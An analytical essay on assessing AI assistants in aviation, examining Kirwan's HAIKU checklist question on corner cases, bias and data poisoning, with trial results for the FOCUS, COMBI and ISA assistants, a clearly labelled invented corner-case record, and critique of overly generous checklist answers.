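Question 39 in Kirwan's published selection reads: "Is the AI robust against edge and corner cases, data bias, and data poisoning?"

This combines three problems that need different evidence. For corner cases, a team would test the assistant in rare combinations of conditions. Data bias means the training data misrepresent the operation, for example by containing too few landings in strong wind. The team would check for it by comparing the data with the airport's real traffic. Data poisoning means someone has deliberately corrupted the data, so the team would check where each record came from and who could have changed it. An assistant could pass one of these checks and fail the other two, so a single yes or no isn't enough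 to record the result.

The question also sets no standard for "robust". No assistant can handle every corner case, so a team that answers yes must mean that its assistant handles particular cases with a tolerable rate of failure. Unless the team states those cases and that rate in its justification, a reader can't tell whether it tested 50 combinations or saw no problem because it tested none.

Kirwan's paper doesn't include an answer to question 39. The answers he published come from the first few areas of the list, and this question belongs to the sixth. He expected the project to publish all its results in its final documentation at the end of 2025. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, the project's page in the EU's database of research results, lists two reports that might contain an answer. One covers the second round of trials, and the other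 covers the accuracy of the AI models and includes plans for what to do if their performance is unacceptable, such as collecting new data. Neither report's description on the page mentions corner cases.

### What people need when the AI is wrong

Other questions on the list matter most when the answer to question 39 is no. One is whether the AI gives an estimate of its uncertainty on request. This is useful to a crew with several minutes to choose an airport. It is much less useful to a tower controller who has little time to reject a new sequence, because the controller must suspect a problem before asking for the estimate. For ISA, an automatic warning would be safer if the estimate is reliable in unusual conditions. Ferdous's experiment with darkened photographs is a reason to test that reliability separately.

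Another question is whether the person can see the data that the AI ignored as well as the data it used. Kirwan and colleagues found an example on paper, before any accident. Flight schools sometimes start training flights without announcing them. Their aircraft appear on the controller's radar without an electronic strip, and ISA leaves them out of its sequence. The sequence may then look orderly even though an aircraft is missing. A short message that ISA has not counted one aircraft on the radar would help the controller more than a long explanation of the proposed order.

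Two questions concern training: whether people learn how the AI typically goes wrong and how to check its results, and whether they have seen it give incorrect advice in a simulator. Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, would also include exercises in which the AI behaves ambiguously and no response is clearly right. They have not tested this, but it's a sensible idea because pilots who have only practised with obvious errors might learn to expect every error to be obvious.

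Kirwan also wants enough displays showing critical information that doesn't pass through the AI. Kirwan and colleagues considered what would happen if the connection between ISA and the controller's screen failed. The screen would keep showing an old sequence that looked normal. A controller could discover the fault by comparing the sequence with the radar or the view from the tower, but only if those don't depend on the same connection. ISA's output appears on the controllers' usual screen in magenta, which nothing else there uses, so they can at least tell which information comes from the assistant.

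The question about having enough skilled people to recover from an AI failure is hardest to answer for FOCUS. Its design assumes a single pilot, so there is no second pilot to notice a mistake. FOCUS also gives its advice when the pilot is least able to judge it. If it highlights the wrong instrument during those 20 seconds, the pilot may follow it because of the same impairment FOCUS was meant to help with. The pilot can switch FOCUS off, but must first recognise the need to.

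Finally, the team needs logs it can use to work out how a failure happened. For a corner case, these should include the AI's inputs, what it displayed, and when the person responded. Otherwise investigators may know that ISA proposed a bad sequence but not whether the controller saw it.

### What the trials found

The HAIKU teams tested the assistants in simulators with licensed pilots and controllers. Five pilots tried FOCUS in the first round and 12 in the second, in an Airbus A320 cockpit simulator, with a scenario in which lightning struck the aircraft. Kirwan reports that FOCUS helped startled pilots quickly regain control and understand the situation, but he gives no figures, and the team was still analysing the second round when he wrote. Twelve pilots tried COMBI. Kirwan says only that "a number of controllers" tried ISA, in a tower simulator in Madrid.

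The day-long review of FOCUS raised 27 issues for its designers to consider. For example, the pilot needs to know whether the assistant is on, and its signals might interfere with other alerts during an emergency. Pilots in the first trial had found the red highlighting too strong and suggested adding a voice, and the team added one. The number of issues doesn't show whether FOCUS became safer. That would require comparing pilots' performance before and after the changes, or comparing the list with the results of an ordinary design review.

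One of the questions is whether people can detect the AI's errors and intervene. Kirwan answers yes for all three assistants, because participants noticed when something was incorrect, usually due to an error in the assistant's database. He adds that no edge cases, hallucinations or alignment errors "have arisen so far".

That statement is little evidence of how the assistants would handle edge cases. If no edge case arose, nobody saw how the assistant or the pilot would respond to one.

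A more generous reading is that the assistants met some unusual conditions and did not fail, but the number of participants is small. If each of the 17 FOCUS pilots flew once without a failure caused by an edge case, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%. For the 12 COMBI pilots, the figure is 22%. More flights per pilot would lower these limits, but not by much if every flight repeated the same lightning strike, because 17 pilots flying one scenario are closer to one test of unusual situations than to 17.

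The statement is also hard to reconcile with the flight-school aircraft. Kirwan and colleagues had worked through ISA's tasks step by step, asking what could disturb each one, and identified a rare condition that ISA did not handle. The trials may not have included that condition, or Kirwan may not have counted it as an edge case. Either way, a few days of pencil-and-paper analysis found a weakness that the simulator sessions apparently didn't reveal.

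Kirwan wants simulations that last months instead of days, so that researchers can see how people's relationship with an AI system changes. This would be a good way to study complacency, which takes time to develop, but it would be slow at finding corner cases. A situation that occurs once every 2,000 hours on average would have only a 39% chance of appearing in 1,000 hours of realistic simulated traffic. A team that already knows about such a situation should add it to the simulation deliberately.

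### A record for one corner case

The following illustrative record is based on the weakness that Kirwan and colleagues found in ISA, but the airport, the test and all the numbers are invented.

An airliner on its way to land is flying much more slowly than expected, which opens a gap in the traffic. ISA proposes to use the gap for a departure. But an unannounced training aircraft is about to land in the same gap, and ISA has not counted it because it has no strip. If the controller does nothing, the departure becomes next in line. The controller still has to clear the departing aircraft for take-off, but a busy controller working down the list might clear it.

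To estimate how often this happens, the team looks at the airport's records. Unannounced training traffic appears in one hour in 200, and an airliner slow enough to open such a gap appears in one hour in 50. If the two are independent, they coincide in one hour in 10,000. The airport is open for 6,000 hours a year, so the team should expect this 0.6 times a year. But controllers sometimes slow airliners because of training traffic. If a slow airliner appears in one in ten of the hours with unannounced training traffic, the two coincide in one hour in 2,000, or three times a year.

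| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A training aircraft without a strip is about to land, and a slow airliner behind it leads ISA to propose a departure in the same gap |
| Expected frequency | 0.6 to 3 times a year |
| Test | Twenty controllers each meet the situation once in a simulator, without warning, during normal traffic |
| Result | ISA proposed the unsafe departure every time. Sixteen controllers rejected it, three let it take effect but held the aircraft, and one cleared it for take-off and had to cancel |
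| What the controller sees | The new order with arrows, and the training aircraft on the radar and from the tower, but no sign that ISA has left it out |
| Time to act | 15 seconds before the new order takes effect, then until the take-off clearance |
| Fallback | Reject the order, switch ISA off and sequence the aircraft by hand. If the runway is not clear, tell the landing aircraft to climb away |
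| Remaining risk | An unsafe clearance in about 5% of these situations, possibly up to 22% |
| Owner | The tower's safety manager, who must approve any use of ISA with this risk and review every real occurrence |

At 5%, an unsafe clearance would occur once every 7 to 33 years, depending on how often the situation arises. At 22% and three situations a year, it would occur about once every 18 months. Either rate is far too high for an error that could put two aircraft on the runway together, so the safety manager should not approve ISA in its present form.

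The test gives each controller only one surprise encounter, because a second would measure how well they remember the first. The team could easily have produced 100 runs by repeating the situation five times with each controller, but the 80 repeat runs would have been poor evidence about a controller who doesn't expect it.

Kirwan and colleagues recommend that ISA automatically fit new strips into its sequence, even when a controller has created them by hand. This would help once a strip exists, but in the record the danger arises before anyone has made one. The team could instead have ISA keep the old order whenever the radar shows an approaching aircraft without a strip, until the controller accepts a new one.

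Engineers can test this change by replaying recorded traffic without a controller. If it worked in all 300 replays, it could still fail up to 1% of the time. If the new safeguard and the controller fail independently, multiplying that rate by the most pessimistic earlier figures gives an unsafe clearance about once every 150 years. But a radar failure could affect both. If the radar misses the training aircraft, ISA will change the order as before, and the controller will have no radar warning either. The view from the tower would then be the only protection. The team should record this as a new corner case, especially for days with poor visibility.

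The change also has a drawback. Controllers in the trials said they would use ISA mainly when they were busy, and on days with many training flights they would have to confirm every new sequence. The team would need to measure whether this leads controllers to accept the proposals without checking them.

None of the 43 questions Kirwan published is about how often a rare situation will occur or who is responsible for the risk that remains. A team needs to know the frequency to decide which cases deserve an expensive test. If nobody is responsible for the remaining risk, the record may be accurate when the team writes it but wrong a year later, for example after a new flight school opens next to the airport.

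### Testing beyond the AI's limits

Question 39 concerns the AI alone, while the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee with particular attention to the US Air Force, puts more emphasis on the team. The committee wants designers to test how people and AI perform together in "off-normal" situations, at and beyond the limits of what the AI can do. An AI system will fail somewhere beyond those limits, so a useful test shows whether the people can still complete the task or stop safely.

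Like ISO 21448 for road vehicles, the committee favours searching for such situations both during development and in service. It also admits that methods for designing and testing resilient teams need more research. HAIKU's list supplies detailed questions for this work, but no methods for measuring robustness.

The committee gives an example of what testing the AI alone can miss. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The clinics' working conditions were the cause, and the researchers discovered this only by going there. This is a reason to test ISA during an ordinary shift at Alicante, the airport it was designed for, as well as in the simulator in Madrid.

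AI can fail on unfamiliar data, a weakness for which the committee cites Cummings, and a person may then have to take on a task that nobody planned. In its advice on requirements, the committee recommends finding out in advance which later steps depend on the AI, so that the team knows what else a failure will affect. Users should also know the AI's limits, and engineers should track changes in the software and in operating conditions that could make its answers worse.

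The committee recommends that, once an AI system is in service, users and supervisors report its erroneous, unusual or unexpected behaviour in a shared record. This is broader than Kirwan's question about logs for analysing failures. A controller who rejects a strange sequence in time has prevented a failure, so there may be no accident report to prompt anyone to check the log. Those rejected sequences are an easy source of corner cases, like the pilot's rejections of the runway camera's guidance in the previous section.

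### Tracing a failure through the team

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a method for finding team failures during design. All three work for Synoptix, a British engineering company. They first draw what the person and the AI each observe, how they interpret it, what they decide and what they do. Then they mark each point where information passes between the two and consider how that exchange could go wrong.

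To avoid relying on imagination alone, they use two sets of prompts. One concerns the person, who might use the AI's output as intended, misuse it, deliberately abuse it or ignore it. The other concerns the output itself, which might be inaccurate, consistently biased, different each time for the same input, too sensitive to small changes or presented without any indication of uncertainty. The output might also get much worse near the edge of the conditions the AI was designed for. This last prompt improves on question 39 because the answer has to describe how performance changes near the edge, not just whether the AI is robust.

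Finally, the analysts trace each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects. Their example is an invented runway-scheduling assistant that closely resembles ISA. They had in mind a real incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. In the example, the assistant recommends a sequence that the controller can't understand in time. One possible cause is unusual data at the edge of the assistant's design conditions, and another is a sequence that keeps changing with small shifts in traffic. After several such experiences, the controller may start to ignore the assistant or follow it without understanding it.

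Applying the method to ISA reveals an easily missed problem with how it handles inaction. ISA counts doing nothing as agreement, whereas in the invented system an ignored recommendation has no effect. A controller who has lost confidence in ISA and stops looking at its proposals, but leaves it on, will therefore accept all of them, as will an overloaded controller. ISA cannot distinguish whether a lack of response means approval, distrust or overload.

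Larwood and colleagues suggest several remedies, including training, monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance, and a warning when the AI approaches the edge of its operational design domain. They acknowledge that the edge may be hard to detect and that checking whether a domain is correct remains an unsolved research problem. They have not tried the method on a real system, so it is unclear how useful it is compared with the step-by-step analysis that Kirwan and colleagues used. The two methods are similar, and both depend on somebody thinking of the training aircraft.

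### The trouble with answering yes

A checklist makes it easy for a busy team to write yes and move on, and Kirwan's published sample gives some reason for concern about this. Of its 17 answers, 14 are a plain yes and none is a plain no. Some of the questions are descriptive, such as whether the AI introduces new roles, and Kirwan may have selected questions that the teams could already answer. But some of the answers are more generous than their own justifications support.

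One question is whether people trust the AI without trusting it too much, and whether they learn to recognise its malfunctions. The answer given is yes, but for the second half it should be no. According to the justification, participants did not trust the assistants too much, because they knew these were prototypes, but nobody had taught them to recognise abnormal behaviour.

In the earlier review of ISA, for example, the review team answered yes to whether the controller can tell when an alert is resolved, because arrows mark the new sequence. But it also noted that some participants had missed the arrows in the first trial. ISA's changes take effect unless the controller objects, so a controller who misses the arrows may agree to a new sequence without knowing it. The answer should have been no until the team had redesigned the arrows and tested them again.

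These examples also support Kirwan's approach. Outsiders can spot the mistakes only because the teams had to write justifications and Kirwan and his colleagues published some of them. The discussion behind an answer can be valuable even if the answer is wrong, as the 27 issues for FOCUS suggest. The danger is greatest when someone counts the answers, since a manager who hears that an assistant has met 150 of 165 requirements won't know that one of the other 15 concerns runway collisions.

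For question 39, a team could replace the yes or no with a set of records like the one for the training aircraft. In that invented test, 19 of 20 controllers avoided an unsafe clearance, and a team in a hurry might well have written "yes, controllers coped". The record includes the same result but also shows why ISA is not ready. A reviewer from outside the design team should also choose a few yes answers and ask to see them demonstrated in the simulator, since people who have spent years on an assistant are poor judges of whether its arrows are easy to miss.
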